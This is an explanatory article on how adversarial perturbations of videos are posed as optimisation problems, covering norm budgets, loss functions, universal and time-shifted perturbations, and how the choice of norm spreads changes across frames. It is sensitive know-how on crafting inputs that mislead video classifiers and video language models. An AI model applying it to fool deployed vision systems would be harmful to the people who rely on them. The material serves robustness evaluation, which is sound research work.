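# Adversarial video perturbations as constrained optimisation under a norm bound

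## Videos as arrays of numbers, and inputs built to mislead a model

An adversarial video is a slightly altered copy of an ordinary video that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or a specific output chosen in advance. The alterations change the colour intensities of individual pixels in individual frames, often by no more than a few per cent of the available range, and a viewer comparing the two videos may see no difference. Researchers compute such videos to measure how easily a model's output changes. They usually treat the search as an optimisation problem, in which they look for a change that produces the desired output and stays within a size limit. Much of the mathematics comes from work on still images, where the subject began, but a video also has a time axis and therefore many more numbers to change.

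### The array and its units

A model receives a digital video as an array of numbers. The video has T frames, each frame is a grid of pixels with H rows and W columns, and each pixel has C values, normally three, for red, green and blue. The clean video X is therefore an array of T × H × W × C values. The modified video X′ and the perturbation δ = X′ − X have the same shape.

These arrays are large. The survey *Video Transformers* (2022), which covers a widely used family of video models, gives 8 to 64 frames as the typical length of a clip and 224 by 224 pixels as a common resolution. A frame at that resolution has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values, so a 16-frame clip has 2,408,448 values. *AdaMAE* (2022) and *VideoMAE* (2022), which describe methods for training video models, both use clips of this size. Both divide the clip into 1,568 blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side,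 with 1,536 values per block.

Other experiments use much larger arrays. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, used 90-frame clips, each containing 13.5 million values. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) used five-second clips of 150 frames at 896 by 512 pixels. Each clip has over 206 million values, although the model under test processes only a few of the frames. In principle, a perturbation can change every value in a clip separately.

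Digital images often use 8 bits per value, which gives whole numbers from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a grey level. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such images discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. Programs rescale the values in different ways before passing them to a model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a scale from 0 to 1 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while the main classifier that Pony and colleagues tested takes values from −1 to 1. Pony and colleagues report perturbation sizes as percentages of the full range, which do not depend on the scale.

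| Scale | Width of the range | One grey level | A budget of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.0039 | 8/255, or 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.0078 | 16/255, or 0.063 |
| Per cent of range | 100 | 0.39 | 3.1 |

A budget without its scale is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more. An epsilon of 0.031 allows 8 grey levels on the 0 to 1 scale but only 4 on the −1 to 1 scale. The best-known picture in the field has this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph with an epsilon of 0.007 and explained that this was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after their network converted it to real numbers. That is roughly right for a range two units wide, but on the 0 to 1 scale 0.007 is nearly two grey levels. More recent papers tend to write budgets as fractions of 255, which helps but still presupposes the 0 to 1 scale. *Vision-Language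 Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which concerns still images, tests budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and gives 8/255 as 0.0314.

Whatever the scale, X′ must remain a valid video, so a value of 253 out of 255 can rise by only two grey levels even if the budget is eight. Szegedy et al. and Pony et al. both add this restriction to the optimisation problem, separately from the limit on the perturbation's size. Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every change to a whole grey level, so changes of less than half a level vanish.

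### What the models take in and return

A video classifier takes one such array and returns K numbers, one for each category, which we can treat as probabilities. The label is the category with the largest number. Kinetics-400, a standard collection of clips for this task, has 400 categories of human action, such as "juggling balls", so a classifier trained on it turns a few million values into 400.

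A video language model takes in a video and a text question or instruction, and returns text (*Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, 2026). A visual encoder first turns the frames into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small part of the picture. The first step of this encoding can group several consecutive frames together (*Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, 2026). A projector, or connector, then converts the tokens into the form that the language model accepts. Designers often merge or pool tokens to save computation, at the risk of losing small objects and short events (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026).

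The language model finally writes its answer one text token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *VideoLatent* (2026) gives the probability of a whole answer Y = (y₁, y₂, …), given the visual tokens V and the question Q, as a product:

$$P(Y \mid V, Q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, V, Q)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Each step is a classification with the model's vocabulary as the categories, which is why methods from classifiers carry over. A wrong output is harder to define than in ordinary classification, where a label either matches the correct one or does not. Many different sentences can answer a question correctly, and *CAVALRY-V* (2025) observes that this complicates any definition of success.

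A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a given answer. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. To find an adversarial video, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, either to raise the loss for the correct label or to lower it for a chosen wrong one.

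The gradient tells which adjustments help. It is an array g of the same shape as X, and each entry is a slope, the rate at which the loss rises when that one value of the video rises and all the others stay put. For a small perturbation,

$$\text{loss}(X + \delta) \approx \text{loss}(X) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

where i runs over every value in the array. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients during training, computes all 2.4 million slopes of the 16-frame clip in a single backward pass.

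The sum in that formula may also explain why changes too small to notice can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If a perturbation moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The rise grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. For the 16-frame clip and a budget of 8/255, it is about 75,600 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all weights had equal magnitude, random signs would typically shift the score by about 49 times m, which is about 1,550 times less.

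This may not explain the behaviour of deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues thought such networks were close enough to linear for the argument to hold, and their evidence was that a perturbation computed on that assumption reliably misled the networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) mentions a different possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

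### Definitions

NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that is similar to the original, for instance under some distance measure, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write the similarity condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance and ε is the budget. They also state the assumption behind the definition, that a change this small leaves the true class unchanged. If X shows a juggler, X′ still shows a juggler, and a model that classifies X′ as "bench press" has made an error. The assumption fails if the budget is large enough for the changes to turn the clip into footage of something else.

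An untargeted search succeeds if the model gives any incorrect output, while a targeted search succeeds only if the model gives one particular output chosen in advance. For a classifier with 400 categories, 399 labels count as success in an untargeted search and only one does in a targeted search. Any targeted success with a wrong label is also an untargeted success, so the targeted problem is never easier under the same budget.

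A norm supplies the distance. It is a rule that gives an array of numbers one overall size, and the size of δ is the distance between X and X′. The norms in common use form a family:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes (l1), and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares (l2). As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is the l-infinity norm. The number of changed values is also called the l0 norm, though it is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count.

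Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on how size is measured. For an array of four values, the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) has an l-infinity size of 4, an l2 size of 5, an l1 size of 7 and an l0 count of 2. For (2, 2, 2, 2), the figures are 2, 4, 8 and 4. The second perturbation is therefore smaller by l-infinity and l2 but larger by l1 and l0. Rescaling the array from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 doubles the l-infinity, l2 and l1 sizes of a perturbation and leaves its l0 count unchanged.

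In a white-box setting, the adversary knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can therefore calculate gradients. In a black-box setting, the adversary can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST says is made mainly to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to a white-box adversary implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

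The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, or fooling ratio, which Pony and colleagues define as the percentage of adversarial videos that the model misclassifies. For targeted searches, it is the percentage to which the model assigns the target label. Two such percentages are comparable only if they include the same videos. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the clean input correctly. If a classifier labels 70 of 100 clean videos correctly, and a perturbation makes it misclassify 35 of those 70 while the other 30 stay wrong, the fooling rate is 50 per cent among the videos it originally classified correctly, but 65 per cent if every wrong output counts. Pony and colleagues followed the stricter practice of removing misclassified videos before they started.

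### From images to video, and the purpose of the exercise

Inputs that mislead a learned classifier are older than deep learning. NIST traces early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004, and dates the modern approach to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find such inputs. One was Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, the date of its later online copy). They worked on handwritten digits and on a detector of malicious PDF files, and searched for the input with the lowest "malicious" score within a maximum distance from the original. A classifier's designer could raise that distance step by step to see how performance degraded.

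The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, in the l2 norm, that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and report finding one that was hard to see for every network and sample they studied. In one demonstration, the altered versions of several photographs were all labelled "ostrich". They also compared computed changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but the model still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

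Work on video followed about four years later. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (March 2018), Wei, Zhu and Su claim to be the first to explore the subject, and Pony and colleagues credit them with the first white-box study of action recognition. Wei, Zhu and Su tested recognition of human actions and found that changing a few frames could be enough to alter the label of a whole video.

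A major reason to search for adversarial inputs, rather than test with random noise, is that random testing is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing. A deliberate search looks for failures directly, so if a capable search finds none, that is strong evidence against accidental failures too. Carlini and colleagues list two other motives, defending against real attackers and measuring how far machine perception still falls short of human perception. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a reason to study the worst case, which is that it is a property of the model itself and doesn't depend on how well any one search method works.

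Real attackers often mislead models without using mathematics. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of solving an optimisation problem.

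## Three ways to write the problem: fixed budget, smallest change, and penalty

An adversarial attack on a video model aims to produce a particular kind of output with a small perturbation. These goals conflict because a larger perturbation usually makes the output easier to change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) writes this as one problem with two quantities to minimise, a loss and a norm. Most search methods need a single quantity, so researchers either cap the norm and optimise the loss, require the desired output and minimise the norm, or minimise a weighted sum of the two.

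### The three forms

Let ℓ(X′, y) be the loss of the model's output on X′ for the label y, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. For an untargeted search, where y is the correct label, the fixed-budget form is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(X+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad X+\delta \in [0,1]^{T\times H\times W\times C}$$

The search varies δ, an array of the same shape as the video, while X, y, ε and the model's parameters stay fixed. The first constraint limits the perturbation's size under the chosen norm. The second keeps every value of the modified video in its valid range, here 0 to 1. In a targeted search with target label t, the objective becomes min ℓ(X + δ, t) and the constraints stay the same.

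This form also applies to models that output something other than a label. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) uses it for models that outline a chosen object in every frame. Its objective is the difference between the outlines for the clean and modified videos, summed over the frames.

The smallest-change form has no budget:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(X+\delta) = t, \quad X+\delta \in [0,1]^{T\times H\times W\times C}$$

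For an untargeted search, the first constraint becomes label(X + δ) ≠ y. The search now finds the size of the perturbation instead of taking it as a setting. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013, minimising the square of the l2 norm, which gives the same solution as minimising the norm itself. The terminology varies between papers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes "constrained" from "optimized" perturbations, and the survey *Security Matters* (2018) calls the smallest-change search "least-cost".

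This form is harder to solve. A label either matches the target or does not, so the constraint supplies no slope to follow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) makes the same comparison: finding the worst input in a fixed region is easier than finding the closest adversarial one. Szegedy and colleagues in fact solved a substitute problem, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain. The substitute is the penalty form:

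$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|\delta\| + A(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X+\delta \in [0,1]^{T\times H\times W\times C}$$

Here A(δ) is a loss that is low when the output is the desired one. It can be ℓ(X + δ, t) in a targeted search and −ℓ(X + δ, y) in an untargeted one. The positive weight λ sets how much each unit of norm adds to the objective. With λ = 0.1, increasing the perturbation's norm by 5 units lowers the objective only if it reduces A by more than 0.5.

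Early work on video used the penalty form. Wei and colleagues tuned a constant λ on training videos, and Pony and colleagues used separate weights for the perturbation's size and its variation over time. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) combined two norms, each with its own weight.

Some papers put the weight on the loss and minimise ‖δ‖² + c·A(δ), so a large c corresponds to a small λ. If c is too small, the result is not adversarial, and if it is too large, the loss dominates and the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* also reports that the best c varies between models and is often higher for models trained with adversarial examples. The usual remedy is to solve the problem repeatedly with different values of c. The documentation for the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*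 (2018) describes a binary search for the smallest c at which the loss term reaches zero. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which deals with data such as loan applications, has many constraints to satisfy at once and treats their weights as variables in the optimisation.

### Keeping pixel values in range

The range constraint belongs in all three forms, although *Security Matters* notes that authors sometimes omit it for simplicity. The simplest way to enforce it is clipping, which replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), a study of models that track objects through video, first brings the perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or 4/255 and then clips the sum of video and perturbation. Clipping cannot break the budget, because the clean value is already in range and clipping can only move the modified value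 closer to it.

When several frames share one perturbation, clipping can change them by slightly different amounts. An increase of 8 grey levels stays 8 at a pixel with value 100 but shrinks to 5 at a pixel with value 250.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the constraint by changing the variable, as *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes. They set

$$X + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

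and searched over w. The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is.

### How the forms are related

Let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that produces the desired output. A budget contains a successful perturbation exactly when it is at least r, so solving the fixed-budget problem at several budgets narrows down r. If a perfect search succeeds at 8 grey levels and fails at 4, then r is above 4 and at most 8. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses this connection in an algorithm that alternates between improving the perturbation δ within the current budget ε and adjusting ε.

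The penalty form has a weaker connection to the other two. If δ* solves it for some λ and has norm r, then δ* also solves the fixed-budget form with ε = r. Otherwise, some valid perturbation δ with norm at most r would have a lower loss, A(δ) < A(δ*). Its penalty λ‖δ‖ would be no higher than λr, so the sum of its loss and penalty would be lower than that of δ*, and δ* would not have been the minimum. The proof requires no assumptions about the model and also works with the squared norm.

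A solution to the fixed-budget form can fail to solve the penalty form for any λ. Suppose that three perturbation sizes are available, 0, 1 and 2, and that the highest attainable loss for the correct label is 0, 1 and 4 respectively. The penalty form minimises λ times the size minus the loss, which is 0, λ − 1 and 2λ − 4 for the three sizes. Size 1 beats size 0 only if λ is below 1, and it beats size 2 only if λ is above 3. No λ meets both conditions, so the penalty form never finds the solution for a budget of 1. It selects size 2 when λ is below 2 and size 0 when λ is above 2.

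In a plot of attainable loss against budget, the penalty form skips every point that lies below a straight line joining two other attainable points. For example, it skips (1, 1), which lies below the line from (0, 0) to (2, 4). There would be no such points if each extra unit of budget added less loss than the last. If the attainable losses at budgets 0, 1 and 2 were 0, 3 and 4, any λ between 1 and 3 would select size 1.

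Even an ordinary cross-entropy loss can leave some budgets that no penalty weight λ selects. Suppose a model has two labels, the correct one leads by a score of 5, and each unit of budget reduces the lead by 5. The cross-entropy for the correct label, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is then 0.007, 0.69 and 5.01 at budgets 0, 1 and 2. The loss hardly changes while the model is confident and rises steeply afterwards, so again no λ selects budget 1, where the label is about to change.

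A researcher who wants a result at exactly 8/255 has good reason to impose that limit directly. Pony and colleagues did this by clipping the perturbation to a stated l-infinity limit when they compared perturbations at equal sizes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also notes that penalty methods do not guarantee that the result satisfies the original constraint. For example, the minimum of the weighted sum may be a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged.

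### Losses for a classifier

A classifier usually computes a score Z_i, called a logit, for each label i, and then converts the scores to probabilities p_i that add up to 1. With cross-entropy as the loss, a targeted search minimises −ln p_t and an untargeted search maximises −ln p_y.

In the targeted case, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees success, because the target then has more than half of the probability. The untargeted loss is a less reliable guide. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second changes the label. A search that maximised cross-entropy perfectly could therefore return a perturbation that fails even when another within the same budget would succeed.

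A margin loss compares the relevant labels directly:

$$\text{targeted: } \max\big(0,\ \max_{i\ne t} Z_i - Z_t + \kappa\big) \qquad \text{untargeted: } \max\big(0,\ Z_y - \max_{i\ne y} Z_i + \kappa\big)$$

The number κ ≥ 0 sets how far the winning label's logit must be ahead of every other logit. If the target's logit is 4, the highest other logit is 7 and κ is 1, the targeted loss is 4. The loss is zero whenever the target leads by 1 or more.

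That floor is useful in the penalty form. In the two-label example above, the untargeted margin loss with κ = 0 falls steadily from 5 to 0 as the budget goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Any λ between 0 and 5 now gives a perturbation of size 1, the smallest change that removes the correct label's lead. With cross-entropy, a larger perturbation can keep lowering the penalised objective after the label has changed.

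Pony and colleagues used a variant that takes probabilities instead of logits. For an untargeted search, let q be the original label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label, plus a required margin m. The loss is q while the original label has the highest probability, q²/m once another label exceeds it by less than m, and zero once the gap reaches m. With m = 0.05, probabilities of 0.60 for the original label and 0.30 for the other give a loss of 0.35, while 0.44 and 0.46 give 0.018. When the loss is zero, the optimisation only shrinks and smooths the perturbation.

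The choice of loss affects measured robustness. Carlini and Wagner compared several objective functions and found that the choice could greatly change how well a search worked. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that the search algorithm Auto-PGD found on average 0.5 to 12.3 per cent more adversarial examples with the MD loss than with other losses, depending on the dataset and model.

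The choice of target also matters in a targeted search. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest. The easiest case amounts to an untargeted search, since the nearest input with the easiest wrong label is also the nearest input with any wrong label. They regarded a direct untargeted search as a faster but often less accurate way to find that input.

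### One perturbation for many videos

So far each video has had its own δ. For a universal perturbation, Wei and colleagues and Pony and colleagues both replace the loss by an average over N training videos:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|\delta\| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n(\delta)$$

where A_n is the loss on the n-th video. The fixed-budget form changes in the same way. The real test is then on videos that were not in the average.

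Minimising an average loss over videos can favour lowering p_y further in a video that the model already misclassifies over turning a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose the loss is ln p_y, the negative of cross-entropy. Lowering p_y from 0.01 to 0.000001 in a misclassified video reduces the sum by 9.2, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 in a correctly classified video reduces the sum by only 4.6. Wei and colleagues instead minimised −ln(1 − p_y), which cannot fall below zero. With that loss, the first change reduces the sum by only about 0.01, and the second still reduces it by 4.6.

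Using the same perturbation for many videos makes the problem much harder. When Pony and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each video, they misled their main classifier on every one, with an average change of 1.0 per cent of the pixel range. A single perturbation for all videos of one class misled it on 90.2 per cent of videos on average, with a change of 13.0 per cent of the range. A single perturbation for all classes misled it on 93.0 per cent, with a change of 15.5 per cent. Their perturbations shifted the colour of each frame uniformly, which left only 270 numbers to adjust, so sharing may add less difficulty when more numbers can be adjusted.

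### Unknown clip start times

A classifier that monitors a continuous stream cuts it into short clips, and whoever computes the perturbation often doesn't know where the cuts will fall. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, studied how this affects the optimisation problem. Their classifier, C3D, reads 16 frames at a time at 112 by 112 pixels. Their perturbation was also 16 frames long and repeated in a loop. If a clip starts at the ninth frame of the loop, it receives perturbation frames 9 to 16 followed by 1 to 8, an order that the original optimisation did not include.

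C3D combines information from neighbouring frames, so the best change to a frame depends on its position in the clip. Li and colleagues showed this by computing perturbations for overlapping clips and comparing the changes to the same frame. When the frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the two changes had an average correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

They then put the shifts into the objective. In simplified form, with Roll(δ, o) for the perturbation moved o frames along its loop, the problem is

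$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{o=1}^{16}\sum_{n} -\ln\Big[1 - p_{y_n}\big(X_n + \text{Roll}(\delta, o)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 10$$

The limit of 10 is apparently in grey levels. Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to generate δ, and scaled its output so that no value could exceed the limit. They wanted to cause errors on only one chosen action, so their full objective had a second sum to keep other actions correctly classified.

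They tried several actions from UCF-101, a collection of clips in 101 action categories, and from Jester, a collection of hand gestures. They present figures for one UCF-101 action, noting that others gave similar results, and for two Jester gestures chosen as representative. For "apply lipstick", the version without shifts misled the classifier on 84.49 per cent of clips when the clip boundaries were known. Averaged over all 16 possible offsets, the rate fell to 68.26 per cent. With shifts in the objective, it was 84 per cent. The difference was larger for gestures:

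| Action | Clips misclassified with no perturbation | Perturbation optimised without shifts, average over offsets | Perturbation optimised with shifts, average over offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick (UCF-101) | 4.5% | 68.26% | 84% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 12.9% | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 6.3% | 57.78% | 79.03% |

The study's 2019 conference version, *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, repeats the success rates but gives the classifier's accuracy on clean UCF-101 clips as 91.8 per cent, not the 96.1 per cent in the 2018 version. Both versions also give 57.78 per cent for two different quantities, one of which may be a mistake. The main finding doesn't depend on that figure, because the gap between the last two columns is also large for the other two actions.

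On one lipstick clip, for example, the perturbation trained without shifts worked only at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15, while the one trained with shifts worked at all 16. (An offset of 15 is a misalignment of only one frame, because the perturbation repeats.) Li and colleagues had already trained the version without shifts on clips with different start times, so more varied clips would not have solved the problem. The perturbation itself also needed to be cut at different points during training.

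If every frame receives the same change, shifting the perturbation makes no difference and the difficulty disappears. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of perturbation, which misled the classifier on 84.64 per cent of "sliding hand right" clips, almost as many as the shifting perturbation did, but on only 70.92 per cent of "shaking hand" clips. They attribute the drop to the larger role of motion in that gesture.

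Pony and colleagues handled unknown start times by drawing a random shift for each video at each step instead of summing over all shifts. Their fooling rate fell from 93.0 to 83.1 per cent, even though the average change rose from 15.5 to 18.0 per cent of the range. Li and colleagues made their attack robust to unknown start times on UCF-101 with almost no loss of effectiveness. This may be partly because their perturbation had about 600,000 adjustable values, compared with 270 for Pony and colleagues.

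### What each form measures

The fixed-budget form answers a yes-or-no question for each video: is there a success within ε? The result for a set of videos is a fooling rate at that budget. If d_n is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for video n, then Cinà and colleagues define the success rate as

$$\text{success}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_n \le \varepsilon]$$

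where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One budget gives only one point on this curve, and models can change places along it. Pony and colleagues computed universal perturbations for four classifiers at four l-infinity budgets, with these fooling rates:

| Budget, per cent of pixel range | I3D | R(2+1)D | R3D | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.2% | 23.3% | 34.3% | 41.3% |
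| 10 | 58.4% | 47.2% | 70.4% | 55.3% |
| 15 | 78.1% | 62.7% | 83.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 77.1% |

MC3 is the easiest of the four models to mislead at the smallest budget and the hardest at the largest, so its ranking in a paper that tested only one of these budgets would depend on the budget chosen.

The smallest-change form gives, for each video, the distance from the clean version to the nearest failure. Researchers usually report the mean or the median. The median is the budget at which half of the searches succeed, and it is still defined if the search fails on fewer than half of the videos. But it doesn't describe the two ends of the distribution, so two models with the same median can differ greatly in how many videos fail under a tiny change.

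In the penalty form, the perturbation's size and success both depend on λ, so a result needs two numbers. With separate perturbations for each video, Pony and colleagues report a fooling rate of 100 per cent at an average change of 1.0 per cent for I3D, and 93.0 per cent at 2.4 per cent for R(2+1)D. R(2+1)D is more robust by both measures. If it had needed larger changes but been fooled more often, the two numbers would not have been enough to rank the models.

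All of these measurements depend on how good the search was. A successful perturbation puts an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, but an unsuccessful search puts no limit on it. Carlini and Wagner showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks on image classifiers from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Their own searches succeeded on every image. Cinà and colleagues reduce the dependence on any one method by running 102 attack implementations on the same image classifiers and taking the smallest distance any of them found for each image. They also found five programming errors in existing attack code.

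## What each norm allows across pixels and frames

All three forms of the problem require a norm, and the choice of norm determines how best to divide the perturbation budget among pixels and frames. Changing every value slightly works better under some norms, while making a larger change to a few values or a single frame works better under others.

### Five measures for a video

Of the five measures, only l2,1 depends on how a video is divided into frames. The other four are the largest change (l-infinity), the square root of the sum of squared changes (l2), the sum of absolute changes (l1) and the number of changed values (l0).

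The l-infinity norm limits the change to each value separately. Changing one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so there is no reason to leave a value unchanged if changing it helps at all.

Under l2, all the values share one budget, and large changes use it up faster than small ones. Changing two values by 1 each gives a perturbation of size 1.41, but changing one value by 2 gives a size of 2. The best perturbation usually spreads over many values, with bigger changes where the gradient is steeper.

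An l1 bound counts a unit of change equally in every pixel and frame, so the attack should first change the pixel value for which the objective has the steepest slope. When that value reaches the end of its valid range, the attack should change the one with the next steepest slope.

The l0 count does not depend on the size of each change. A change of one grey level adds as much to the count as a change from black to white, so only the range constraint limits how large the changes can be.

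The l2,1 norm measures each frame with l2 and adds up the results:

$$\|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2$$

where δ_t stands for all the changes in frame t. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), a monograph on norms that produce zeros, covers the general case, in which the variables fall into groups. Such a norm acts like l1 between groups and like l2 within a group. It tends to set whole groups to zero but doesn't encourage zeros inside the groups that remain. For a video, the groups are the frames.

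### A linear example

Suppose that a video has two frames with two values each, and that a model's score is linear, with gradient (3, 4) in frame 1 and (1, 0) in frame 2. If we ignore the valid range and allow a perturbation of size 1, the best choices are:

| Norm limited to 1 | Change to frame 1 | Change to frame 2 | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 8 |
| l2 | (0.59, 0.78) | (0.20, 0) | 5.10 |
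| l1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| l2,1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 5 |

The table has no row for the l0 count because l0 limits how many values change but not how far each one moves, so the score could rise without limit. If each value could also move by at most 1, changing one, two or three values could raise the score by up to 4, 7 or 8, respectively.

The l2 solution changes both frames, while the l2,1 solution uses the whole budget on frame 1. Changing only frame 1 gives a rise of 5. A change of 0.1 to frame 2 adds 0.1, but the change to frame 1 must then shrink to stay within the bound. Under l2, it shrinks from 1 to √(1 − 0.01), or about 0.995, which lowers the rise by 0.025, so the total increases. Under l2,1, it shrinks from 1 to 0.9, which lowers the rise by 0.5, so the total decreases.

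The four rises are the *dual norms* of the gradient. A gradient's dual norm is the largest rise that a perturbation of size 1 can produce when the score is linear. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state that, to a first approximation, the best perturbation with an lp size of ε raises the loss by ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of l-infinity is l1, so we add the slopes and get 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The l2 norm is its own dual, which gives √(9 + 16 + 1) = 5.10. The dual of l1 is l-infinity, which gives the largest slope, 4.

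For l2,1, the dual norm is the largest l2 size that the gradient has in any single frame. This follows from two inequalities:

$$\sum_t g_t\cdot\delta_t \;\le\; \sum_t \|g_t\|_2\,\|\delta_t\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(\max_t\|g_t\|_2\Big)\,\|\delta\|_{2,1}$$

The first inequality becomes an equality when the change in each frame is proportional to that frame's gradient, and the second does when only the frame with the largest gradient changes. In the example, the gradient has size 5 in frame 1 and size 1 in frame 2, so the answer is 5.

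Real models are not linear, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term seemed to dominate in their experiments with image classifiers. As the change to one frame grows, the loss may become less sensitive to further changes in that frame, and using the remaining budget on another frame can then have more effect. An l2,1 search on a real model can therefore end up changing several frames.

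The penalty λ‖δ‖₂,₁ sets a threshold for each frame. A small change to a clean frame improves the objective only if the gradient in that frame has an l2 norm above λ. With λ = 2, frame 1 in the example exceeds this threshold but frame 2 does not. A squared l2 penalty has no such threshold because, for a small enough change, the penalty is negligible compared with the gain from any nonzero gradient.

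### Equal budgets are not equal changes

The l-infinity solution raises the score by 8 and the l1 solution by 4, but the l-infinity solution is also a bigger change, so these figures don't show that l-infinity perturbations are twice as effective. Its l2 size is 1.73. Scaled down to an l2 size of 1, it raises the score by 4.62, less than the l2 and l2,1 solutions do.

The mismatch grows with the number of values. If all d values change by the same amount ε∞, the lp size is

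$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend this formula for choosing comparable budgets. Here it is applied to a change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour video, along with the corresponding l2,1 size:

| Measure | One frame | Sixteen frames |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2 | 12.2 | 48.7 |
| l1 | 4,722 | 75,559 |
| l2,1 | 12.2 | 194.8 |

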